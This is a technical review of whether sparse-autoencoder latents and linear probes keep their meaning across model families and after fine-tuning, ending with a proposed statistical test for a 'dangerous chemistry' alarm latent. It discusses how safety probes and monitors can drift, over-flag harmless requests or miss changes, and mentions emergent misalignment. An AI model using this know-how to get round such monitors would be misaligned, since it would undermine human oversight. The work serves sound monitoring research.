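A rotation can't connect models of different widths, so SharedSAE gives each model its own encoder and decoder but uses one list of latents for all of them. It was trained on Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, at about 85% of each model's depth. The list has 32,768 latents, of which 128 fire at a time. Latent 8,319, for instance, has a separate encoder direction and decoder direction for each model, but it fires on the word "free" in all four, so it needs only one label.

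The tokenizers split text differently, so "1989" may be one token in one model and two in another. The researchers lengthened each model's stretch of tokens until all four covered the same text, then used the activations at the end of each stretch. In 93% of cases, a single token was enough.

For half of the training, the four models choose the active latents together:

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}\Big(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}\Big),$$

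where $a_m$ is model $m$'s list of scores. Dividing by the length stops Gemma, whose activations are much larger, from outvoting the rest. For the other half, one model picked at random chooses for all four, so that each learns to use the dictionary alone. Unlike in a crosscoder, each model keeps its own firing strengths. Training minimises the error in rebuilding each model's activation from its own code, plus the error in rebuilding it from each of the other models' codes.

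When each model selects latents on its own, the shared dictionary explains 80.3% of the variance on average, which is 96.6% of the 83.1% that separate dictionaries explain. Under the same condition, the researchers then tested whether the models select the same latents and whether the firing strengths agree. For comparison, they matched each latent with its most correlated partner across separately trained dictionaries.

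| | Shared dictionary | Separate dictionaries, matched | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents that all four models choose for a token | 59 of 128 | not defined | about 3 |
| Top 50 activating positions that two models share | 31.5 | 13.5 | 0 |
| Median correlation of firing strengths | 0.785 | 0.428 | about 0 |

The correlation is 1.8 times as high as the one matching gives, and about the same as the 0.77 that the researchers got by matching two dictionaries trained from different seeds on the same Qwen model.

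The third test was whether the latents mean the same thing in each model. The researchers generated labels for 100 latents and scored them in each model with FADE, a framework whose clarity score measures how specific and unambiguous a label is. Shared labels that reached a clarity of 0.9 in a given model averaged 0.979 in that model. Labels that reached 0.9 in at least one model averaged 0.850 across all four. Only 17.2% of the latents passed this second filter, so the transfer result is based on about 17 labels. Separate dictionaries had similarly low pass rates, of 4 to 10% per model, so sharing a dictionary doesn't explain the poor labels.

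Some labels that are clear in one model family are considerably less clear in another, which the published averages hide. Judging by the pass rates, the average label in the transfer test reached a clarity of 0.9 in about 2.5 of the four models. For the overall average to be 0.850, clarity in the remaining models must have averaged roughly 0.64. Part of this drop is expected, because some labels selected for a high score in one model will have scored high there by chance.

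A second test found more agreement between the models. For each of 90 latents, the researchers wrote four labels, one from each model's own examples. All four labels named the same concept for 88 of the latents. But the researchers had selected most of these latents partly because their firing strengths agreed across models, so the figure describes the most consistent part of the dictionary.

The latents' roles in prediction match less closely across models than their labels do. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.52 for scores of how well a latent reflects the input and 0.48 for scores of its effect on the output.

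### How much of the agreement comes from training?

Training rewards two of the three properties the researchers tested, choice and strength. The models have to share one set of active latents, and each model's firing strengths have to be good enough to rebuild the others' activations. High scores on these two properties therefore show, in part, that the training worked.

In an earlier, smaller experiment, the researchers removed the reward for rebuilding other models' activations. The median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the number of top positions shared by all four models fell from 20 to 10 out of 50. So the reward accounts for some of the agreement, but not all. The models were still required to share their active latents, so the experiment doesn't show how much agreement would remain if nothing in training encouraged it.

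Their main answer is that training never rewards agreement in meaning. That is true, but if training makes two latents fire on the same text, their labels will also tend to agree. The researchers also compared the decoder directions, which doesn't involve choosing latents. SVCCA was 0.34, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, and RSA was 0.31, compared with 0.00. They acknowledge that this evidence is weaker.

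A better defence is that training can't make an encoder detect something the model's activations don't contain. Each encoder is a single linear layer that reads one activation, and the tests used text that the dictionary hadn't trained on. The median correlation was still 0.72 on Wikipedia, a source absent from the dictionary's training data. So all four models must contain information about the same concepts in a form that a linear encoder can read. But a dictionary trained on only one of the models might not divide that model's activations into these concepts.

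For the same reason, a shared dictionary is a poor way to find features that only one family has. On 20,000 tokens, 1,397 latents seemed to belong to a single model, but only 305 of them still did on 100,000 tokens. Judged by encoder scores before any selection, just 24 latents responded in only one model, 21 of them in Gemma. Cross-architecture crosscoders, which reserve latents for each model, are better suited for this.

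A model with random weights would be a useful control here too, because some of its latents for single words would probably match latents in the trained models.

### Attaching new models to a frozen dictionary

If the shared features are general, adding a new model should not require changing the dictionary or its labels. Kim, Mun and Han (2026) test this in *One Adapter Pair per Model*. They first learn a shared space of 3,072 dimensions, rather than starting with a shared dictionary. Each model has a linear adapter into the space and another out of it, and all models share two small networks in between. Training brings activations for the same text close together and pushes those for different texts apart. An ordinary SAE then learns a dictionary from the pooled activations, with no information about which model each one came from.

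For any two of the four original models, the SAE's active latents had an overlap of about 0.6, with 24 of 32 the same. In SharedSAE, two models used separately share about 78 of 128. OLMo 2 7B, which was added after the space was fixed and wasn't used to train the SAE, had the same overlap with the others. This SAE's training objective didn't reward agreement between models, which is an advantage over SharedSAE, but the objective for the space it reads did. The SAE is also less accurate than a dictionary made for one model. Running the models on its reconstructions raised prediction loss by 0.19 to 0.40, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for separate dictionaries.

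Kim and colleagues also chose models that were likely to work. They fitted a linear map between each of nine candidates and Llama 3.2 3B, then checked how often a translated activation was closest to the one for the same text, out of 4,096 texts. Four candidates succeeded at least 98% of the time. The other five, including Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B, succeeded less than 5% of the time, so the researchers left them out. They later added ten more models successfully, but all came from the same four families as the original models.

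Even for the models that passed, the linear maps explained only 35 to 44% of the variance, which is enough to recognise which text a model is reading but far from a full translation. The failures don't prove that the rejected models have different features. Gemma 3 4B may have failed because of the method, since SharedSAE included Gemma 3 1B with little trouble, though at a different layer.

SharedSAE's most relevant test for fine-tuning used Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a chat model whose base version was already in the dictionary. The researchers trained only a new encoder, decoder and offsets for it. The fit was 1.006 times that of the chat model's own dictionary. The chat model's firing strengths had a median correlation of 0.786 with those of the four original models, the same as the originals had with each other. Hunyuan 1.8B, from an unrelated company, fit about as well, at 1.010.

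The researchers conclude that labels from base models carry over to this chat model. This is encouraging, but the new encoder was trained partly to match which latents the original models selected. If chat training had made the old "dangerous chemistry" direction fire on bleach, the new encoder could learn a slightly different direction that still picks out poisons. The label would then look stable even though the old latent's meaning had changed. A stricter test would run the base model's encoder unchanged on the chat model and compare when the two encoders fire. If they differ, the chat model still has the concept, but an alarm built on the old latent needs a new encoder.

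## Does a feature that looks the same do the same work?

A probe can still detect a concept after fine-tuning has rotated the concept's direction by 30 degrees, and a latent can match a concept's direction almost perfectly without ever detecting it. Comparing directions is therefore not enough to tell whether an old detector still works. Steering has to be tested separately, because the direction that best detects a concept is often not the one that best changes the model's output.

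### Equal scores and equal outcomes

Psychologists distinguish measuring the same thing in two groups from forecasting the same outcome. A test has invariance of prediction if people with equal scores have equal outcomes on average, whichever group they belong to:

$$\mathbb{E}(Y \mid X, \text{group}) = \mathbb{E}(Y \mid X).$$

Here $X$ is the test score and $Y$ is a later outcome, such as job performance.

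One might expect a test with measurement invariance to have invariance of prediction as well. In the 1990s the psychologist Roger Millsap showed that the two generally conflict when the groups differ in the construct. His result applies when the score and the outcome both depend on one construct, in the same way in both groups, and the score also contains random error that is unrelated to the outcome. If we put the score and the outcome on the construct's own scale, the expected outcome for a person with score $x$ is

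$$\rho\,x + (1 - \rho)\,\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the group's average on the construct and $\rho$ is the test's reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from the construct. An unusually high score is partly luck, so the best forecast lies between the score and the group's average.

Suppose a test's reliability is 0.8 and the two groups average 0 and 1. A score of 2 then predicts an outcome of 1.6 in the first group and 1.8 in the second, even though the test is invariant at every level. The predictions match at every score only if the test has no error or the groups have the same average and spread. If equal scores do predict equal outcomes in groups that differ, the score or the outcome must be biased.

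The same conflict arises for latents, though their on-off firing doesn't fit the formula. Suppose a latent fires on 80% of the chats in which the model represents danger and on 5% of the rest, both before and after fine-tuning. If the model represents danger in 3.5% of chats before and 11% after, the share of firings that are correct rises from 37% to 66%. The latent's firing is then much better evidence of danger, even though the latent detects danger only as well as it did before.

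Fine-tuning is also often meant to change the model's behaviour. For example, developers train a model to refuse requests it used to answer, and it may have already recognised those requests as dangerous before the training. We therefore can't tell whether a latent's label is right just from whether its relationship to the model's behaviour has changed.

### How a direction can turn without spoiling a probe

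The best evidence on reusing detectors after fine-tuning comes from probes rather than latents. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests, then ran each probe unchanged on two models derived from the same base. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by distillation, which here means fine-tuning on text written by a stronger model.

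The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. Tsatsos tested each probe on kinds of prompt left out of its training. The table shows how far the direction of the average difference between unsafe and safe prompts rotated, and how the probe's AUROC for ranking unsafe prompts above safe ones changed.

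| Base model | AUROC on the base model | Turn, distilled | Change in AUROC | Turn, chat | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

The probes ranked prompts about as well as before, and the size of the turn didn't predict the change in performance. The result also held on a second set of prompts, where the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 450 training prompts, and a loss of about 0.05 is still possible for one distilled model.

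This can happen because a probe's score for an activation $x$ is $w \cdot x + b$, so the score changes only when $x$ moves along $w$. Let $m$ be the average unsafe activation minus the average safe one. The gap between the average unsafe and safe scores is $w \cdot m$, and any change in $m$ perpendicular to $w$ leaves the gap unchanged.

If $w = m = (1, 0)$ and fine-tuning changes $m$ to $(1, 0.58)$, then $m$ turns by 30 degrees but the gap is still 1. If $m$ instead turns by the same angle without getting longer, it becomes $(0.87, 0.5)$ and the gap shrinks by 13%. Even then, if the scores are normally distributed with an unchanged spread, an AUROC of 0.90 would fall only to about 0.87.

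In the first case, a newly trained probe could also use the second coordinate and do slightly better than the old one. Tsatsos found that new probes beat the old ones by 0.006 to 0.033 in all eight derived models.

Distillation turned the harmfulness direction by about as much as it turned 38 control directions, which Tsatsos built from unrelated properties of the prompts, such as their length or whether they began with "How". A researcher who finds that a "refusal" direction has turned by 30 degrees should therefore first check how far arbitrary directions have turned in the same model.

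However, a stable AUROC doesn't show that the probe measures harmfulness. On the second set of prompts, the base-model probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The probes' AUROC on this set was 0.67 to 0.84, while a classifier that used only the text reached 0.64. The probes seem to respond partly to how harmful a prompt sounds, so the label "harmful request" overstated what they detect even before fine-tuning.

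The alarm threshold also needs checking. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68% of the harmless requests that sound harmful. This may again be a failure of scalar invariance, which AUROC can't detect. A company that reused one of these probes without resetting its threshold could block most of these requests.

### Has the model changed, or the probe?

Researchers often train a new probe on the fine-tuned model and compare its scores with those of the old probe on the old model. This changes both the model and the probe at once. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, separated the two changes by applying both probes to both models.

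The researchers tested whether a model that plays a historical figure starts to represent that person's beliefs as true. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each of 30 characters, including Charles Darwin. For each character, they also trained a new truth probe on the fine-tuned model, using the same true and false statements they had used for the original probe. The table gives the average score over 14,400 statements, where a higher score means "more true".

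| | Original probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.891 | −1.317 |
| Fine-tuned model | −1.242 | −1.606 |

The drop from the top left cell to the bottom right cell is 0.715. The crossed design separates this into an average of 0.320 from changing the model and 0.395 from changing the probe. The two effects are nearly independent, because changing the model causes a drop of 0.351 with the original probe and 0.289 with the new one.

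More than half of the apparent change came from the probe, although the two probes' directions were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97. The probes therefore probably differed mostly in their zero points and scaling, which cosine similarity doesn't measure. For this reason, Sturgeon and colleagues based their main conclusions on differences between kinds of statements and on rescaled scores. Fine-tuning raised the scores of falsehoods that the character would have believed by only 0.05, on a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

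Emergent misalignment had a larger effect. After training on bad medical advice, the direction that separates true from false statements had turned considerably, so using a new probe might have produced the apparent change in beliefs. To check, the researchers also scored the misaligned models with the old probe and scale. The table shows how far denials of historical atrocities moved toward the "true" end.

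| Model | Cosine between old and new probes | Rise, each model with its own probe | Rise, old probe for both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.48 |

The rise appears with either method, so the new probes didn't create it, but its size is less certain. The first method resets the scale for each model using ordinary true and false statements, which removes any shift that affects all statements. The second method keeps the old scale, so it would count such a shift as a change in belief. In Qwen 3 8B, a shift of this kind could explain much of the gap between 0.16 and 0.52.

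Fine-tuning can also change the scale of a probe's scores. The researchers gave Llama a more intensive form of character training and measured how much more it raised the scores of falsehoods the character believed than of falsehoods the character would have rejected. The difference was 0.04 with the old probe, 0.20 with a new one, and 0.39 with the old direction rescaled on the trained model. The old direction still picked up the change, but true and false statements had probably moved closer together along it, so the old scale made the change look small.

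### An old truth probe on models with false beliefs

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, applied one fixed truth probe to many fine-tuned models. They used invented documents, for instance about a fictional AI company, to give chat models new beliefs and odd habits. Training on such documents can also make a model treat other invented things as real. They compared training the chat model directly with grafting, in which they trained the base model on the documents and added the resulting change in weights to the chat model.

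They tested the probe on ordinary statements, such as facts about cities, and on statements about whether particular people, companies and objects exist. The table gives the probe's AUROC on each set.

| Model | Training | True or false, ordinary statements | Real or invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | none | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 14B | direct | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 14B | grafted | 0.99 | 0.75 |
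| Llama 3.3 70B | none | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | direct | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | grafted | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The ordinary statements work like anchor items. In Qwen, the old probe still separated them almost perfectly after direct training, so a general failure of the probe doesn't explain the fall from 0.84 to 0.65. Qwen's own answers changed in the same direction. It gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real before training and a 55% chance after direct training. This is fairly good evidence that the model changed and the probe still measured much the same thing.

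The AUROC for Llama barely moved because the probe still put real and made-up things in nearly the same order, but the average gap between its scores for the two fell from 28.6 to 11.1 percentage points. Llama's answers also separated the two much less, so someone who looked only at the AUROC would have missed the problem.

### The best detector is often a poor way to steer

In all of these studies, the probe only has to detect a concept. A direction can detect a concept well but have little influence on what the model writes, even without fine-tuning. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues showed this in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), using a truth probe in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to answer incorrectly when judging whether statements were true or false.

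They ranked the 16,384 latents of a dictionary by how well each decoder direction lined up with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each latent. Only 22 latents were in the top 200 of both lists, though chance would give about two. They then removed 16 latents at a time and measured how often the answer switched and how far the probe's score moved.

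| Latents removed | Answers that switched | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 5% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 6% |
| Chosen by alignment and firing strength together | 17.6% | 40% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The latents most aligned with the probe moved its score more than three times as far as those high on both lists, but changed only half as many answers. Alignment doesn't measure how strongly a latent fires. When Tiwari and colleagues took firing strength into account, they found the most influential group. The decoder cosine between a base-model latent and a fine-tuned one also leaves out firing strength, because it compares only directions.

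Most of the switches went from "True" to "False", so removing these latents didn't make the model more honest. The study also covers only one layer of one model.

Noise is one reason the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best direction for steering. Suppose a concept raises coordinate A of an activation, and the same random noise affects both A and another coordinate, B. The best detector subtracts B from A, because that cancels the noise. The best way to add the concept is to raise A alone. Steering along the detector's direction would also lower B, which the model may use for something else.

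Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They tried a series of directions, ranging from a detector that corrects for such noise to the plain difference between average activations with and without a concept. For a fair comparison, they adjusted the steering strength so that each direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

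In all three models, the best directions for steering truthfulness and sentiment were closer to the plain difference than the best detectors were. The best truthfulness detectors had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 but only 21 to 64% of the plain difference's steering effect. The best sentiment detectors steered about as well as the plain difference.

### Does steering transfer less well than detection?

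Sadeghi and Becker then used linear maps fitted on neutral text to move the directions between the three models. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the receiving model's above-chance AUROC, and transferred steering directions had 44 to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own direction. Transfer preserved steering less well than detection in 11 of the 12 combinations of models and concepts.

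The comparison slightly favours detection because the AUROCs are close to their maximum, where a large loss of separation lowers them only a little. The probes kept 65 to 79% of their separation, which was still more than steering kept in nine of the 12 cases. Nine of the 12 results were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers set in advance. The maps fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment worse than neutral text, which may explain part of the steering loss.

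This looks like a real tendency, and it fits SharedSAE, where latents' labels agreed across models more than their roles in prediction did. But it concerns models from different families. A fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so we should expect steering to transfer better between the two. Some direct evidence supports this. Kassem and colleagues found directions by comparing base and fine-tuned models, then used them to produce the new traits in the base models. Galichin and colleagues could influence refusal in a chat model with latents from a base model's dictionary. Neither result shows how much of its original effect a base-model direction keeps after fine-tuning, and Tsatsos's study of fine-tuned models included no steering.

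### Close matches that never fire

In Bal's tiny network, 9% of the matched latents in the good dictionary and 77% in the poor one never fired for their feature. Removing a latent that isn't firing changes nothing, so Bal calls these latents causally inert.

The 77% is a share of all 22 matched pairs, although Bal presents it as a share of the features that passed a cosine threshold of 0.90. Only about a tenth of the features in that dictionary passed. When Bal repeated the experiment with stricter control over the computation, 18 features in the poor dictionary passed, and three of them (17%) had inert latents. Those three matches had cosines between 0.986 and 0.9995, so a stricter threshold would not have removed them all.

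"Inert" also describes only a latent's failure at detection. The inert latents in the good dictionary, and these three in the poor one, all belonged to pairs of features that pointed in opposite directions along the same line. When Bal steered toward the feature that the latent failed to detect, that feature rose 143 to 310 times as much as the other features moved on average. Gemma showed the reverse pattern, as the latents best aligned with the truth probe moved its score a lot but switched few answers.

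Among the latents that did fire, Bal found that removing one with a higher decoder cosine usually had a more specific effect. The correlation was 0.86 in the good dictionary but only 0.47 in the poor one. If the same holds in real models, decoder cosine is least informative when a dictionary fits badly, as an old dictionary may after heavy fine-tuning.

Good matches in the real GPT-2 dictionary also had much less specific effects than those in the good toy dictionary. Removing a matched latent typically changed the model's scores for words related to its concept 1.6 times as much as its scores for words related to other concepts. In the good toy dictionary, the ratio was 134. One GPT-2 latent was the closest match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so matching by direction alone could give it any of those eight labels.

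## How would one test a real fine-tuned model?

To test whether a label still holds after fine-tuning, researchers can decide how large a difference they will accept, then run the old latent on both models using texts that people have graded by hand. The seven-step procedure below is a proposal. Other researchers have published its parts, but nobody seems to have combined them on a fine-tuned language model. The example throughout is the invented "dangerous chemistry" latent, which a company uses to flag chats.

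### Step 1: Fix the claim and the tolerated difference

The company could test whether the latent still catches clear requests for dangerous chemistry and sets off few extra false alarms, which is more specific than claiming that "the label still holds." It then needs a limit for each part. Suppose it screens 10,000 chats a day, nearly all of them harmless. Each rise of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate sends about 100 more chats a day to human reviewers. If the reviewers can handle 200 more, the limit is two points. The company might also accept a drop of up to five points in the share of clear requests the latent catches.

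Researchers should write these limits down before looking at the tuned model, or they may pick limits that the results happen to meet. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* builds this into a pipeline called predict, intervene, validate. Researchers register a prediction before generating the test data, intervene on the network with proper controls, and then check that the claim holds in new conditions without retuning. When Bugaud tried this on small recurrent networks, 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds.

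Which steps matter also depends on the claim. Using the latent as an alarm mainly requires the test on graded texts, while a claim about steering requires testing the latent's effect on the output. Claims about what the model represents internally are the hardest to test because they require anchors.

### Step 2: Measure the noise

The company trains at least three dictionaries on the base model with different seeds and scores the label several times on fresh samples of text, because changing only the seed or the sample can produce large differences. It also fine-tunes a control model on the same amount of unrelated, harmless data to see how much any fine-tuning changes the latent.

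The testing code needs checking too. Bal wrote 37 automated tests for an audit of dictionaries, including tiny cases that one can work out on paper. For example, removing a latent that never fires must have exactly zero effect. In a test of fine-tuning, comparing the base model with itself must show no change.

### Step 3: Fit a ladder of dictionaries

The company starts with the old dictionary and, at each step, refits more of it to the tuned model's activations. The figures below are invented and assume a dictionary of 65,536 latents and activations of 2,304 dimensions.

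| Refitted parts | Numbers refitted | FVU, tuned model | FVU, base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| Thresholds and offsets | 68,000 | 0.330 | 0.297 |
| Thresholds, offsets and encoder | 151 million | 0.320 | 0.293 |
| Everything | 302 million | 0.300 | 0.285 |

The last column is a control, because extra training improves the fit a little even when the model hasn't changed. Refitting everything lowers the FVU by 0.100 on the tuned model and by 0.015 on the base model, so fine-tuning accounts for about 0.085 of the reduction. Refitting only the thresholds and offsets recovers 0.067 of that, or almost 80%. In this example, most of the misfit is a shift in zero points (a scalar failure), which is easy to repair.

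If refitting only the encoder greatly improves the fit, the old decoder directions still work but the old encoder no longer detects them well. If the fit recovers only after refitting the whole dictionary, either the directions have rotated or the tuned model uses some that the old dictionary lacks. Ghosh and colleagues found that dictionaries reconstruct well long before their latents become reproducible, so refitting the whole dictionary needs plenty of data.

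The comparison is fair only if about the same number of latents fire at every rung. Lower thresholds let more latents fire, which improves the fit by itself. The company should also remove any massive-activation direction, then measure FVU on text it didn't use for refitting. The psychologists' cut-offs for a drop in fit come from simulated questionnaires and don't apply here. A better rule is to count a gain only if it exceeds the control's gain with every seed.

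If the decoder directions seem to have turned, a permutation test can show whether the choice of texts explains the change. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used such a test on language models that imitate individual people. For each item in a personality questionnaire, they measured its loading, which is how strongly it was connected to the other items for the same trait. They then repeatedly shuffled answers between the human and model groups, and flagged an item if the real difference in loadings fell outside the 95% bounds of the shuffled differences. They flagged more than half of the items in one questionnaire and fewer than half in another.

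For a dictionary, researchers could estimate a latent's direction separately in each model, swap the two models' activations on a random half of the texts, and estimate both directions again. With millions of tokens, this test will detect even tiny rotations. It also doesn't account for differences between seeds, so a rotation should exceed the seed baseline too.

The ladder evaluates only the dictionary as a whole, so the company still has to test the old latent by itself.

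### Step 4: Test the latent on graded texts

The company collects chats of similar length without using the latent to choose them. People who see only the text grade how strongly dangerous chemistry is present in each chat, until there are 200 chats where it is absent, 200 where it is weak (such as a question about which cleaning products not to mix) and 200 where it is strong (such as a request for a poison recipe).

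The harmless chats should include near misses, such as perfume recipes. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* searches for sentences that closely resemble a latent's activating texts but don't activate it, because these are better at exposing a label that is too broad. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested vision models with pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly, and checked whether the matching latents switched on and off correctly. Such pairs are easier to make with text, since one can change "poison" to "perfume" and leave the rest of the request alone.

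Klotz and colleagues also let several latents stand for one concept and count the concept as detected if any of them fires. The company could do the same if its dictionary has separate latents for poisons and explosives.

The company then runs both models on all 600 chats and counts the chats in which the old latent fires at least once. These counts are invented.

| Dangerous chemistry in the chat | Fires in base model | Fires in tuned model | Odds ratio |
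|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 4 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 5.44 |
| Weak | 80 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.50 |
| Strong | 170 of 200 | 172 of 200 | 1.08 |

The odds ratio for harmless chats is (20 × 196) / (180 × 4) = 5.44. The Mantel-Haenszel ratio combines the three levels. Each level has the same number of readings, so the division by $N_k$ cancels:

$$\alpha_{\text{MH}} = \frac{20 \cdot 196 + 100 \cdot 120 + 172 \cdot 30}{180 \cdot 4 + 100 \cdot 80 + 28 \cdot 170} = \frac{21{,}080}{13{,}480} = 1.56.$$

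Test makers usually convert this to the delta scale, $-2.35 \ln \alpha_{\text{MH}}$, which gives about −1.05. The minus sign means only that the latent fires more readily in the tuned model. Absolute values between 1 and 1.5 count as moderate DIF.

The "moderate" rating doesn't show that the false-alarm rate rose fivefold, from 2% to 10%. Suppose 9,500 of the day's 10,000 chats are harmless, 300 are weak cases and 200 are strong ones. The number of alarms then rises from 480 to 1,272, and the share that concern any dangerous chemistry falls from 60% to 25%. The average understates this change because it gives the harmless level only about 5% of the weight (720 of the 13,480 in the denominator), although nearly all real chats are harmless.

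The Mantel-Haenszel method assumes that the odds ratio is the same at every level. Penfield (2003), in *Applying the Breslow-Day Test of Trend in Odds Ratio Heterogeneity*, recommends adding a test for a ratio that rises or falls steadily across levels, and running each test at a significance level of 2.5% to keep the overall false-positive rate near 5%. The tuned model's latent fires on 20, 100 and 172 chats at the three levels, but with a constant ratio of 1.56 we would expect about 14, 101 and 176. The trend statistic is about 6.1, above the cutoff of 5.02, so the test rejects a constant ratio. The result is approximate because the formula assumes different people in the two groups.

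Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the industry's rule for flagging large DIF often has low detection rates, even in large samples. So it is safer to report the firing rates at every level alongside any summary.

### Both models read the same texts

Each of the 600 chats in the table has two readings, so a standard test that treats the readings as two independent groups would get the uncertainty wrong. McNemar's test uses only the chats whose two readings differ. If nothing has changed, a difference is equally likely in either direction.

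The result depends on which chats set off the latent each time, not just on the totals. In the middle row, the latent fires on 80 chats before fine-tuning and 100 after. If all 80 still set it off and 20 new ones do too, the disagreements split 20 to 0, and the p-value is about two in a million. If only 50 chats set it off both times, the disagreements split 50 to 30, and the p-value is about 0.03. A test for independent groups gives about 0.04 in both cases because it uses only the totals. The company therefore has to save the reading for each chat.

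A researcher can compute a confidence interval for the Mantel-Haenszel ratio by resampling the chats. Each round draws 200 chats from each level with replacement, keeps both readings of each chat together, and recalculates the ratio. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the ratios is the 95% confidence interval. If many chats come from one user or one template, the researcher should draw them as a group.

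### A non-significant difference may still be too large

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, especially in a small sample. In *Statistical Equivalence Testing Approaches for Mantel–Haenszel DIF Analysis*, Casabianca and Lewis (2018) note that test makers normally keep an item unless there is enough evidence of DIF. They propose swapping the two hypotheses, so that test makers assume DIF until the data rule it out.

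A simple way to do this is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the change and check that all of it lies within the tolerated difference. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each limit. The next table uses invented numbers to show this check for false alarms, with the two-point limit from step 1.

| Harmless chats | Fires in base only | Fires in tuned only | Rise in false alarms | p-value (McNemar) | 90% interval |
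|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 3 | 1 point | 0.63 | −0.6 to 2.6 points |
| 2,000 | 10 | 30 | 1 point | 0.002 | 0.5 to 1.5 points |

With 200 chats, the difference is far from significant, but the company can't claim equivalence, because a rise of 2.6 points is still plausible. With 2,000 chats, the difference is clearly real and small enough to accept.

In the main example, false alarms rise by eight points, so that part of the claim fails. The part about clear requests could still pass. If ten strong chats stopped setting off the latent and twelve others started to, the 90% interval for the change would run from −2.9 to 4.9 points, which rules out a drop of five points.

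### Testing thousands of latents

If a company tests all 16,384 latents of a dictionary at the 5% level and none has changed, it will still flag about 820 by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that the usual ways of validating features, including interventions, don't control the share of false discoveries. Educational testing has the same problem. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, from the US testing organisation ACT, warns that when only about 5% of items are flagged, a sizeable proportion of the flags could be errors. Stricter thresholds would remove some of these errors but miss more items with real DIF.

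The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is the usual compromise. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th is at most $0.05\,k/16{,}384$, and flags the first $k$ latents. If it flags 300, about 15 should be false alarms. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) used this correction to test the effects of removing latents. But the guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in certain ways, and latents that compete for places in a TopK dictionary may not meet that condition.

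Khera avoids that requirement by using e-values in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*. An e-value is a number that can't be negative and averages at most 1 if nothing has changed (*E-values as statistical evidence*, 2026). *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) explains it as the winnings of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis of no difference.

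In our example, the gambler starts with 1 dollar and could bet half of their money on each disagreement between the models, always predicting that the latent fires only in the tuned model. A correct prediction multiplies the money by 1.5, and a wrong one halves it. If 17 of the 18 disagreements among the harmless chats match the prediction, the gambler ends with $1.5^{17} \times 0.5 \approx 493$ dollars. If nothing had changed between the models, the bets would be fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars would be at most one in twenty. The researcher can therefore check the total after every chat and stop as soon as it reaches 20 dollars. With an ordinary p-value, repeated checking would produce extra false alarms.

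Khera's correction for many latents (e-BH) flags the top $k$ if the $k$-th largest e-value is at least $16{,}384/(0.05\,k)$. An e-value of 493 is enough only if at least 665 latents score that high, and a latent on its own would need 327,680. If the company had named ten latents in advance, one on its own would need only 200, so it helps to decide early which latents matter.

Khera tested whether removing a latent affects GPT-2's output on the task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence. The procedure kept six of 89 candidate latents, and five of those six had published interpretations that fitted the task. Using this procedure to test for changes after fine-tuning would be new.

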